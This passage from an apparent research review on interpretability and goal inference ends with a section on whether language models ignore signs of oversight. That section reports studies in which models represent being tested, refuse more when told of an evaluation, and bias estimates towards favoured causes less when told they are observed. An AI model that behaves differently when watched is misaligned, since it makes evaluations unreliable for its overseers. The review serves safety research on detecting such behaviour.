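Correlations in the data impose another limit. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study cases where the task label is correlated with the concept to be erased. They prove that any eraser that hides the concept from all linear probes must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept linearly detectable among inputs with the same task label. They tested this on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept was the presence of a chest tube. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without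 one.

After LEACE, the X-ray representations still revealed who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had seemed to work because an attacker trying to detect tubes from the representations did worse than someone who knew only the diagnosis. As with the flag, the information could be recovered only once another fact was known, in this case the diagnosis.

These problems make both outcomes of an erasure experiment ambiguous. If behaviour stays the same after a researcher erases information about monitoring, the model may be using some that the eraser missed. If behaviour changes, the eraser may have damaged something else that is correlated with monitoring.

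It may also be unclear what the absence of a concept means. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for disease detection, where a patient can simply lack a symptom, and avoids it for concepts such as occupation, where removing one value implies another. The flag M has the same problem. Suppose the network's output is C + M(S − C), which equals the shape S when M is 1 and the colour C when M is 0. If M is replaced with its average, ½, the output is ½ whenever shape and colour differ, a value the network never produces on a real input. Patching in the opposite value of M instead gives the output for the opposite situation.

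*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions by how completely they change the target concept and how little they affect other concepts. Every method tested involved a tradeoff between the two, but interventions that switched a concept to another value tended to be more complete and more reliable than those that removed it.

### Do interventions create unnatural states?

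The output of ½ illustrates a general objection to internal interventions. If an intervention puts the network into a state that no input would produce, the network's response may have little to do with how it normally works.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are common. Suppose the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin. Combining the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) with the second coordinate of the state (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.4 times as far from the centre as the furthest natural state. The researchers also found that three popular kinds of intervention on real models moved states away from their natural distribution.

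An intervention can give a misleading result if it puts the network in an unnatural state. In one example, a small network has a unit that stays at zero for every natural input. Adding the average difference between two classes changes the network's decision on both inputs from the second class, as a researcher would hope, but for one of them the new decision comes entirely from that unit. An intervention may also seem harmless in the contexts tested but change the output in others.

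The objection is strongest for steering. Shih and colleagues examined two cases in which steering worked well: changing present-tense verbs to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. The steering vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural difference between a run that performs the task and one that doesn't, and they stopped working when shrunk to natural size. Copying in the natural state at the same layer and token had less than 2% of the effect of patching that token at every remaining layer. These results show that the steering wasn't imitating the natural state, though that state may still matter, since the model may normally collect information about the task over many layers.

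One reply is to measure how unnatural the edited states are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that its edits changed the length of the states by at most about 10%, within the range of natural variation, and barely changed their direction. The edits moved the states by similar amounts at several token positions, but only the edits at one position affected the model's behaviour, which general disruption wouldn't explain. A small edit can still point in an unnatural direction, so this evidence only reduces the concern.

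Researchers can also keep their edits close to natural states. Grant and colleagues used a method that searches for the directions encoding a variable, and added a small penalty for unnatural states. In a Llama-based model, this reduced the divergence from natural states without making the interventions less accurate. When they trained the method on a modified penalty alone in an artificial task, the divergence was 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual objective, and the interventions were more than 99% accurate in both cases. Avitan and colleagues restricted their eraser to natural directions. Without this restriction, it left more of the target concept behind and more often exceeded the limits on damage to other concepts.

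A difference between an edited state and a natural one can't affect the output if it lies only in directions that all later layers ignore. The objection about unnatural states also doesn't apply to comparisons of paired inputs, since the network produces all of its own states. If a cue changes behaviour in paired prompts, and patching between the same prompts locates the effect, unnatural states are an unlikely explanation for both results. An effect that appears only under strong steering is much weaker evidence that the model uses the information.

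### Training a model to ignore a cue

Paired inputs can be used for training as well as testing. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond in the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. Their main example is sycophancy, in which a model adopts a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. They compared two methods:

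- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which they took from earlier work, records the model's answer to a question without the cue, then fine-tunes it to give that answer when the cue is present.
- Activation consistency training (ACT), which they introduced, penalises the distance between the internal states on the prompt with the cue and the original model's states on the prompt without it. It covers only the text at the end that the two prompts share.

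Both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. But in Gemma 3 4B, BCT made the internal states with and without the cue more different while making the answers more alike. Anyone who judged the model's use of the cue by its effect on those states would have concluded that the model was becoming more dependent on it. The researchers also warned that models might learn to ignore too much.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this concern in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT and two newer methods, AttCT and RMCT. The training cue was a suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is B", placed before a multiple-choice question. AttCT matches the model's attention patterns with and without the cue. RMCT uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested answer equally often with and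 without it.

All four methods made the models follow suggestions less often, whether the suggestions were wrong or correct. On questions that the models got wrong without help, correct and wrong suggestions lost about the same amount of influence, with differences between −2 and +7 percentage points. The training rewards this, since a model can satisfy all four objectives by ignoring the suggestion completely. Two versions of BCT whose training answers took account of whether the suggestion was right mostly weakened the effect without making it selective.

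The effect of the training also depended on where the suggestion appeared in the prompt. When it came at the end, ACT and AttCT reduced the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions by less than a tenth. Position affected RMCT on Llama the least.

The researchers tested whether the models had lost the mechanism that carries the cue by intervening on a known circuit of attention heads. Some of these heads read the suggested letter, and others pass its effect on to the answer. For the errors that the cue still caused after training, the researchers replaced the activity of these heads with their activity on the prompt without the cue. This corrected 60–91% of the errors, about the same share as in the original models. Doing the same with random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

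So none of the methods removed the circuit. The test covers only the cases where the cue still worked, so it doesn't show how the models resisted the cue elsewhere. For ACT and AttCT, copying attention weights from the trained model into the original suggested that most of the improvement came from layers before the circuit. Both models are small and gave only single-letter answers, and the patching results for Llama come from one training run. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model can respond less to a cue while keeping the circuit for responding to it.

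A similar loss of selectivity occurs in a very different task. Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, trained networks to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a graph. They also trained the networks to ignore extra material attached to the graph through a single link, because it cannot change which of the original links belong to the answer. Material attached through two links can change the answer.

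After training, the networks responded to only 66–79% of the two-link attachments that changed the answer, down from 97.6%. Their accuracy on unedited graphs of the training size hardly changed, and they still responded to about 99.5% of answer-changing edits to a link's cost. A test that changed only costs would have missed this harm. To check whether a model has learned to ignore just an irrelevant cue or a whole class of inputs, researchers therefore need to test it with relevant cues of the same form as those used in training.

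## From ignored information to goals

A cue in a network's input may matter to the network's goal even if careful tests find no sign that the network keeps or uses it. A network's goal here is the objective that best explains and predicts what it does across situations, including new ones. Similarly, a chess player who is never seen glancing at the clock may still be playing a timed game. The player may be careless, may always have had time to spare in earlier games, or may have glanced while the observer looked away.

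A goal *depends on* a cue if the best action under that goal changes with the cue in at least one situation. A goal can depend on a cue without mentioning it. For example, a company that cared only about profit would still watch for inspectors if inspections could cost it money.

The inference from "the network ignores the cue" to a conclusion about its goal relies on five premises:

1. Training optimised the network for some goal, and did so well.
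2. Keeping information has a cost, so the network tends to lose what its goal doesn't require.
3. The cue varied during training.
4. The researcher's instrument would have found the cue if the network had kept it.
5. Few rival goals would ignore the same things.

The first four bear on whether the goal depends on the cue. Identifying the goal also requires the fifth.

### Did training give the network a goal?

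Behaviour alone cannot establish what an agent is trying to do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. A robot that always drives to its charging station may value being there and plan well, or it may value being elsewhere and always choose the actions that serve that goal worst.

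The second account is hardly more complicated than the first. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, and describing the reversed pair takes only two extra minus signs. Some absurd pairs are simpler than any sensible one, such as a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that outputs the observed policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring a reward requires assumptions about the planner that observation cannot supply.

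Researchers who study a trained network know how it was made, so they know more about it than an observer knows about a stranger. Reinforcement learning makes actions that led to reward more likely, so it is unlikely to produce a planner that works backwards. This is a good reply to the charging-station example, but it doesn't show that the network acquired the goal its trainers rewarded, or that it has only one goal.

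Language models can also respond to things that their task doesn't require. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move through grids towards a goal square. One version contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

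The same experiment shows why a mistake doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the goal. The researchers decoded the model's internal map of the grid and worked out the best moves on that map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. For example, a model may walk into a wall because its internal map has the wall in the wrong place.

### Relevant information

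If training did give the network a goal, how much would the network have to know to pursue it? Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, introduced a measure called relevant information. As *Don't Believe Everything You Hear* (2014) defines it, this is the lowest mutual information between the state of the world and the agent's action among all strategies that achieve at least a given average payoff. With X for the state, A for the action and U for the payoff, it can be found by minimising

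I(X;A) − β E[U]

This is like the information bottleneck, but with payoff in place of information about a target. A higher β puts more weight on payoff.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, and an agent earns a point for entering the right one. For the agent to succeed every time, its action must carry 2 bits of information about the object's location. Succeeding 90% of the time requires only 1.37 bits, and succeeding half the time requires 0.21. By the data-processing inequality, any representation that alone determines the action must contain at least that much information about the location.

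van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, applied the same idea to information about the goal itself. Their simulated agent moved through six connected rooms towards a target that changed from run to run. It could achieve close to 90% of the maximum payoff with half the goal information that the best policy used. So even a well-optimised agent may ignore some of what its goal depends on, if the loss is small.

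They also point out that, because mutual information is symmetric, an agent that uses as little information as possible about its goal also reveals as little as possible about it through its actions. In their simulation, the agent took the same route for many targets and committed to a particular one only at places such as the crossing points between doorways, so an observer would learn most by watching there.

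Van Dijk and colleagues use examples from biology to argue that processing information takes resources. A resting blowfly uses about 10% of its energy on its retina, and fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes over many generations. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives a reason that also applies to machines: an agent that retains a lot of information needs a large set of internal states.

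A large neural network already has room to keep a cue it doesn't need. It performs the same multiplications whether or not its states contain the cue, and the usual loss function doesn't penalise keeping information. The experiments with probes found many facts that networks had kept without needing them. The premise that training discourages a network from keeping unneeded information is therefore plausible for narrow networks and for training that penalises information, but weak for large language models. Where the premise is false, a network will usually keep a cue whatever its goal, so finding the cue in its states is little evidence of what the goal is.

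### The Good Regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" proves much less than its title states. If success did require a model of the world, gaps in the model would show what success didn't require. In the paper, a regulator observes the state of a system and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible without needless randomness. The theorem shows only that such a regulator always takes the same action in the same state.

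*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the original theorem to regulators that observe only part of the system, and notes that the result concerns a regulator's inputs and outputs, not its internal structure. In some cases a good regulator takes the same action in every state. One commenter objected that a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without modelling anything.

John Wentworth, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, proved a repaired version that does constrain what the regulator keeps. In this version, the regulator first sees X and stores a summary Z. It then sees a second input Y, which determines the decision problem it faces, and it has to act on Z and Y alone. The theorem has four conditions:

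- The regulator maximises expected utility.
- It must store information from X before it sees Y.
- Z contains as little information about X as the best play allows.
- Y can pose enough different problems. If two values of X imply different probabilities for the hidden state of the world, then for some Y the best strategy must differ between them.

Under these conditions, Z merges two values of X if and only if they imply the same probabilities for the state of the world. Any distinction Z ignores is therefore irrelevant to every problem the regulator might face, which is close to what an inference from ignored information to goals requires.

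However, the third condition assumes that the regulator discards whatever it can, which is in doubt for large networks. The fourth makes the summary useless for identifying goals, because a regulator that has to be ready for so many problems keeps all the information X contains about the world, and its summary is the same whichever problem it will face. The summary would reveal more about the regulator's goals if Y posed only a few problems. For example, a regulator that only had to name an object's shape or colour could drop the monitoring flag.

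### Rational inattention

Economists have studied agents that choose what to notice. In the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims pioneered, an agent decides how accurately to observe the world, pays a cost for accuracy, and then acts on what it has seen. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents a test by Caplin and Dean for whether behaviour fits this theory. The analyst knows the true state in each trial and sees the agent's actions in at least two environments with different rewards. The behaviour fits if some set of rewards and attention costs satisfies two conditions:

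- Given what each action reveals about the agent's observations, no other action would have had a higher expected reward.
- The agent could not raise its total reward by exchanging its levels of attention between environments.

Suppose an agent guesses the monitoring flag. A correct guess earns a reward of 1 in one environment and 3 in another, and the agent is right 60% of the time at the low stakes and 80% at the high stakes. Its expected rewards add up to 0.6 + 2.4 = 3. If it swapped its levels of attention between the two environments, they would add up to 0.8 + 1.8 = 2.6, so it passes the test. The extra attention would add 0.2 to its expected reward at the low stakes, where the agent doesn't use it, and adds 0.6 at the high stakes, where it does. The agent's penalty for the extra attention must therefore be at least 0.2 and at most 0.6.

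An analyst who doesn't know the payoffs can conclude much less. Payoffs of 10 and 30 with an extra cost of 4 would explain the same choices, and so would payoffs of 1 and 2 with an extra cost of 0.3. The test therefore returns a set of possible payoffs and costs that explain the data equally well. If the data come from only one environment, the agent always passes the test. The method also assumes that attention costs the same in every environment.

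A set of possible goals can still be useful for prediction. In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) found that most of the groups of YouTube users they studied behaved as the theory of rational inattention predicts. They used the estimated utilities to predict how the groups would comment.

Under the theory, an agent ignores a cue either because the cue has no value to it or because the value is less than the effort of attending to the cue. If knowing the flag would raise the agent's reward by 0.1 but attending to it would lower the reward by 0.2, the agent will ignore the flag even though its goal depends on it. Raising the stakes can distinguish these explanations. An agent that still ignores the flag when a mistake would reduce its reward by a hundred times as much probably has no use for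 it.

### Did the cue vary during training?

A network has no reason to learn to detect something that never changed. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows both what good performance forces an agent to distinguish and where that pressure ends. The agent faces a family of tasks, each of which amounts to a bet between two incompatible predictions. Its regret on a bet is the share of the best possible success rate that it gives up, which equals

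w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability that it makes the worse bet, and m is how far the true probability lies from ½.

Suppose one prediction comes true 90% of the time when the flag is on and 10% when it is off, so m is 0.4. Always making the worse bet would give a regret of 0.89. An agent that cannot distinguish the two situations has to bet the same way in both. If they are equally common, it makes the worse bet half the time, and its average regret is 0.44. Low average regret therefore shows that the agent distinguishes them.

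If the flag is on in only 1% of the tasks, an agent that ignores it and always bets as if it were off has an average regret of 0.009, which is easy to miss. If the flag is never on, ignoring it adds no regret. As Nayebi remarks, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. The agent might still have a goal that depends on the flag, in the sense that it would act on the flag if it could recognise it.

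If researchers have the training data, they can answer this objection by checking that the cue appears often and that the rewarded action changes with it. Text from the web covers almost every subject, so for a language model trained on it, the objection is most serious for cues that appear only after people start using the model.

### Would the instrument have found it?

The limits of probes and interventions apply fully to research on goals. Arghal and colleagues tried to decode what was in each cell of the grid from GPT-OSS-20B's internal states. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a probe with a hidden layer 75.7%. Accuracy fell from about 75% before the model reasoned about its move to 60% afterwards. When the researchers patched single layers at the positions where the probes had decoded the map, the model's choice of moves did not change. They had to patch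 all the layers at once to get an effect.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave the coding model Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B programming tasks with several steps. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output represents the next step. Given this output, another run of the same model described the step correctly in words in about 90% of cases, even when the output came from three tokens before the model began writing the step. Copying the output into a program in another language often made the model carry out the same step there.

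A researcher could easily have missed this, because the same method failed on the full internal states of the layers where the heads are concentrated. Ablation could also have been misleading. When the researchers prevented the 122 heads from reading the task, the model could still complete most steps, and its performance fell sharply only when they did the same to 250 heads. They propose that the model repeatedly works out its goal from the prompt instead of carrying it forward from token to token. If so, the goal can guide every step even when a search for a stored copy finds nothing. Because the goal comes from the prompt, a claim about what such a model is trying to do has to specify the prompt.

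Researchers can partly answer this objection by planting signals of known strength, as with probes. This shows which cues the instrument would have found, provided they plant the signals in the form and place the network would use.

### How many goals would ignore the same things?

If the goal in the three-bit example is to give the right yes-or-no answer for each of the eight inputs, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which answer is right. Only 16 of them don't depend on the flag, so if we learn that the network ignores the flag because its goal doesn't depend on it, we can rule out the other 240. If it also ignores colour for the same reason, and its answer varies, only two rules remain: naming the shape correctly and naming it wrongly every time.

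No study of what the network keeps can separate these two, because both need exactly the same bit. Similarly, an agent that seeks an object and one that avoids it both need to know where it is. If the agent is competent, watching it make a single choice would be enough to tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse ambiguity, in which two opposite rewards produce identical behaviour.

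Opposite goals can require different amounts of information. In the four-room example, an agent that seeks the object needs 2 bits, but one that avoids it needs only 0.42, since it can choose at random among the other three rooms. This difference appears only if the agent keeps no more information than it needs. A network with spare capacity may represent the object's exact location whichever goal it has.

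A theorem about optimal policies shows how little the amount of information can reveal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an environment with n states and m actions. For each state and action, there is a probability of moving to each state next. An observer starts out knowing nothing about these probabilities and treats every set of them as equally likely. The observer then learns which policy is optimal for some reward that depends on the state. For every reward that isn't constant, the policy provides exactly

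n log₂ m bits

of information about the environment. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits, whether the reward favours one state, penalises it or ranks all ten. The proof runs as follows:

1. The policies are deterministic and depend only on the current state, so there are mⁿ of them.
2. In almost every environment, exactly one policy is optimal. The difference in value between two policies is an analytic function of the transition probabilities, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. The injectivity theorem for language models uses the same fact.
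3. Swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into one where another is best, and doesn't change volumes. Each policy is therefore best in an equal share of environments.
4. Learning the best policy narrows the possibilities to 1/mⁿ of the original volume, which is log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

What those bits are about can still depend on the goal. With three states and two actions, the best policy for reaching state 1 and the best policy for reaching state 2 each provide 3 bits, but the first policy's bits are mostly about which actions lead to state 1, and the second's are mostly about which lead to state 2. Someone who knew only the number of bits could not tell the two goals apart, but someone who knew what the bits were about might. In the simpler case of the three-bit input, a network that names shapes and one that names colours each need 1 bit, the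 first for shape and the second for colour.

Policies with opposite goals can provide the same information about the environment. With two states and two actions, an agent that seeks state 1 always picks the action more likely to lead there, and an agent that avoids state 1 picks the other. Both policies provide the same 2 bits, which identify the action more likely to lead to state 1 from each state.

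The theorem concerns what an optimal policy reveals about how the world works, not what a representation keeps about the current situation, so it doesn't directly measure what a network discards from its input. It also depends on the observer's initial ignorance of the environment. Environments where some moves are impossible, such as mazes, have zero volume in the space of all possible environments, so the formula need not hold for any particular maze. Still, the theorem is a strong reason not to infer goals from a total number of bits.

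### A network that solved mazes

These problems combine in a small network studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Other researchers had trained the network by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the 5×5 block of squares in the top-right corner. The 2023 study placed the cheese anywhere in the maze, and the network sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and went to the top-right corner.

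Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes that contained a square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They used just three distances, such as the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, to predict whether the network would reach the cheese, and their predictions were 82.4% accurate. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. They concluded that the network had several goals and that context affected which one it pursued.

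At one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that correspond roughly to the maze) tracked the position of the cheese. Replacing these 11 channels' values with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's most likely move at the deciding square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel could send the network towards the corresponding part of the maze.

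Someone who had found the 11 channels but had never seen the network run would probably have concluded that it sought cheese, which would have been wrong in many mazes. The channels are equally consistent with avoiding cheese. A search for the other goal, the top-right corner, might have found nothing. In mazes of one size that corner never moves, so its position has no entropy, and a network can head for it without representing any fact that varies.

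Asking what the network ignored would not have helped either, because it kept information about the cheese's position even in mazes where it went to the corner. The training history was more informative, since it showed that reaching the cheese and reaching the corner had earned the same reward. Moving the cheese then showed that the network had partly learned both goals.

### A null result as evidence

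A null result (a test that finds no trace of the cue) can be evidence that the goal doesn't depend on the cue even if the premises are uncertain. Suppose a null result has a probability of 0.6 if the goal doesn't depend on the cue and 0.3 if it does. Because the result is twice as likely in the first case, it doubles the odds that the goal doesn't depend on the cue. Odds of 9 to 1 would become 18 to 1, raising the probability from 90% to about 95%.

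The premises determine these two numbers. For example, they could arise as follows. The network drops the cue 50% of the time if its goal doesn't depend on it, and 12.5% of the time if its goal does, perhaps because the cue was rare in training. When the network has kept the cue, the test misses it 20% of the time. A null result then has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 in the first case and 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3 in the second. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each premise matters:

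| Assumption | Null if the goal doesn't depend on the cue | Null if it does | New odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.60 | 0.30 | 18 to 1 |
| The test never misses | 0.50 | 0.125 | 36 to 1 |
| Information is cheap, so the network drops an irrelevant cue only 15% of the time | 0.32 | 0.30 | 9.6 to 1 |
| The cue never varied, so the network drops it half the time whatever its goal | 0.60 | 0.60 | 9 to 1 |

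In the last two rows, the null result provides almost no evidence about the goal. When information is easy for a network to keep, most null results occur because the test misses a cue that is there, and this is about equally likely whatever the goal. Finding the cue is also evidence, and with the original numbers it would lower the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

A second test that also finds nothing adds less evidence than the first, because both tests examine the same network. Their results are not independent even once we know whether the goal depends on the cue, so the second result does not double the odds again, to 36 to 1. Even if the tests' misses were independent, two null results would have a probability of 0.52 if the goal does not depend on the cue and 0.16 if it does, which would bring the odds to 29 to 1. Ten null results would bring them to about 36 to 1, whereas doubling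 the odds each time would give over 9,000 to 1. The odds can go no higher than about 36 to 1, because more tests can only confirm that the network dropped the cue, and a network sometimes drops a cue that its goal depends on.

In practice, the misses are rarely independent either. Two linear probes on neighbouring layers tend to miss the same nonlinear signals. If the second test misses 80% of the cues that the first one missed, two null results give odds of only 20 to 1. If it misses all of them, the odds stay at 18 to 1. A different kind of test, such as comparing outputs on paired inputs, adds more evidence because it fails for different reasons.

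## Testing whether a model ignores signs of oversight

A model that behaves well only when watched gets the same test results as one that always behaves well, and more tests of the same kind can't distinguish them. Evidence that a model ignores every sign of oversight would rule out the possibility that it behaves well only when watched.

### Noticing a cue and acting on it

A model that ignores a sign of oversight may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it and behaved the same way anyway. The second case is much more reassuring, because a model that failed to notice one sign could behave differently when it encounters a clearer one.

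Here, a model *notices* a test if its internal states represent the situation as a test, in a form that a specified decoder can read. Different internal states alone are not enough, because different prompts almost always produce different states in a language model. The model may also write that it thinks it is in a test. It *acts on* the cue if its output changes when only the cue changes.

In its published principles, Anthropic similarly allows its Claude models to point out a suspected test but asks them to behave consistently whether or not they are being tested. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains this policy and calls the consistency "evaluation invariance".

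### Do models represent being tested?

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured what models represent separately from what they say. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families.

The researchers built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, they subtracted the last-token state for the evaluator prompt from the one for the user prompt, averaged the 16 differences and scaled the result to length 1. The probe scores a new prompt by how far its last-token state extends in that direction, so a low score means the prompt looks like a test.

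The test set contained 100 real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection and 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The researchers report AUROC, which here is the chance that a random benchmark prompt looks more test-like than a random conversation. Guessing gives 0.5. Every model scored above 0.7 at its best layer, while random directions stayed near 0.5. Other layers scored lower, and some in the Olmo models fell below 0.5.

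Few outputs showed signs that the model was aware of being tested. Each model answered 1,000 MASK prompts three times, and GPT-5.4 scored every output for this awareness, from 0 (no sign) to 3 (the awareness changes the model's answer). At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0, and nearly all the others scored 1, for a weak or ambiguous hint.

This figure depends on the judge's instructions. With looser instructions, the same judge gave positive scores to 57–67% of outputs from the Olmo models that had gone beyond basic training. The researchers then read 80 outputs, from four models, that had scored 0 under the strict instructions and at least 75 out of 100 under the loose ones. Only four of the 80 outputs explicitly mentioned evaluation. Most of the disagreement came from models reasoning about a role or instruction they had been given, so the lower figure is more believable.

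The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19 and the mutual information never exceeded 0.04 nats, about what random directions gave. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the two are unrelated, because all 1,000 prompts came from one benchmark and nearly all the outputs had the same score, which left little for the probe to predict. Only 0.17% of Nemotron's outputs scored above 0, so even a perfect predictor would have had only about 0.014 nats of mutual information with the scores.

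Heidari and colleagues also steered four of the models along the probe's direction. Pushing towards "evaluator" raised the average score by about 1.5 in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often produced nothing. At the strongest setting they tried, the added vector was as long as a typical state, so the earlier objection about unnatural states applies. The experiment measured only what the models said about testing, not whether they behaved better.

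The Olmo developers publish their models at several stages of training, so the researchers could check when the signal appears. It was already present in the base models, which had learned only to predict text. It became clearer after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. After that it barely changed, and the probe directions from all later stages had cosines of at least 0.998 with one another. The share of outputs with any stated awareness rose during training, from 0.5% to 3.2% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.9% to 6.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model. The effect of steering grew from stage to stage in the smaller model, but at the larger size steering had the most effect on the base model.

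A signal in a base model is not very surprising, because exam questions and casual conversations continue differently, and telling them apart helps a model predict text. So the signal's presence doesn't show that the model uses it for anything beyond prediction.

### Testing or format?

A probe that separates benchmark questions from conversations may have learned to detect the benchmark format rather than anything about being tested. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated a prompt's format from its purpose in Llama-3.1-8B by adding test items in conversational form and real user requests that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows the share of prompts that two linear probes at one layer labelled as evaluation.

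| Prompts | Probe trained on benchmarks and chats only | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test items | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way was detecting format. Rewriting the user requests in a formal academic tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect on the probe.

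*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) takes the right-hand column as evidence of a genuine signal about context, but the probe could have learned to recognise the sources of the text instead. The conversational items all came from one dialogue dataset, and a single model rewrote all the user requests. Neither probe labelled any prompt from two standard sets of harmful requests as evaluation, although those sets exist for testing models. Devbunova studied only one model and doesn't claim that the model lacks a representation of testing.

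Heidari and colleagues avoided the training problem by matching their 16 pairs in style and length. But their test still compared MASK with WildChat, which differ in format, topic and length. In Nemotron, when they averaged the probe's score over all the tokens in a prompt, the middle layers separated MASK from WildChat, but put MASK on the opposite side from the two benchmarks they had used to set the threshold. A direction that represented testing should put all three benchmarks on the same side. So there is strong evidence that models distinguish benchmark-like text from conversation, but much weaker evidence that they represent being tested.

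### Changing the cue

Paired prompts can show whether a model acts on a cue. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, used them to test four open models in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English. Each model answered 199 harmful and 200 benign requests in every language, with no note or with one of four notes in front. A second model, which couldn't see the note, judged whether each answer was a refusal. Averaged over models and languages, the notes changed the refusal rate by these numbers of percentage points:

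| Note | Harmful requests | Benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Responses are logged for service quality | +2.5 | +0.4 |
| Responses are logged and a safety team reviews them | +7.1 | +1.8 |
| A machine-style tag that marks a safety evaluation | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| This is a formal, scored safety evaluation | +13.8 | +3.9 |

These models don't ignore signs of testing. The explicit note increased refusals of harmful requests in all 24 combinations of model and language, by an average of 14.4 points in the Indic languages and 10.6 points in English.

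Monitoring alone had a much smaller effect, which wasn't significant in two of the four models. "Oversight" is therefore too broad a category for one test. A researcher who tried only the note about logging might have concluded that those two models ignore oversight, even though a different note would have changed their answers.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on honesty. They asked models to estimate obscure quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the reverse. An unbiased model's estimates should fall on the good side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell there about 90% of the time, which is a bias of about 0.8 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means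 always falling on the good side.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on some of the models, adding a sentence to tell them that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour. The bias shrank in almost all of them. It nearly vanished in Claude Opus 4.7 and became slightly negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Telling a model explicitly that it is being tested may work by reminding it to be careful, whether or not it believes anyone is watching. Betley and colleagues found that the standard instructions Claude receives on its public chat service also often reduced the bias greatly. A better experiment would include a control note that asks for care without mentioning a test. Telling a model about a test also doesn't show whether it would have noticed one by itself. But in both studies the models noticed the cue, and their answers changed.

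### Does stated awareness change behaviour?

Developers often look for statements such as "this may be a test" in a model's written reasoning. Evidence from 2026 conflicts on whether these statements correlate with the model's behaviour. If they did, developers could discount the results of tests in which the model makes them.

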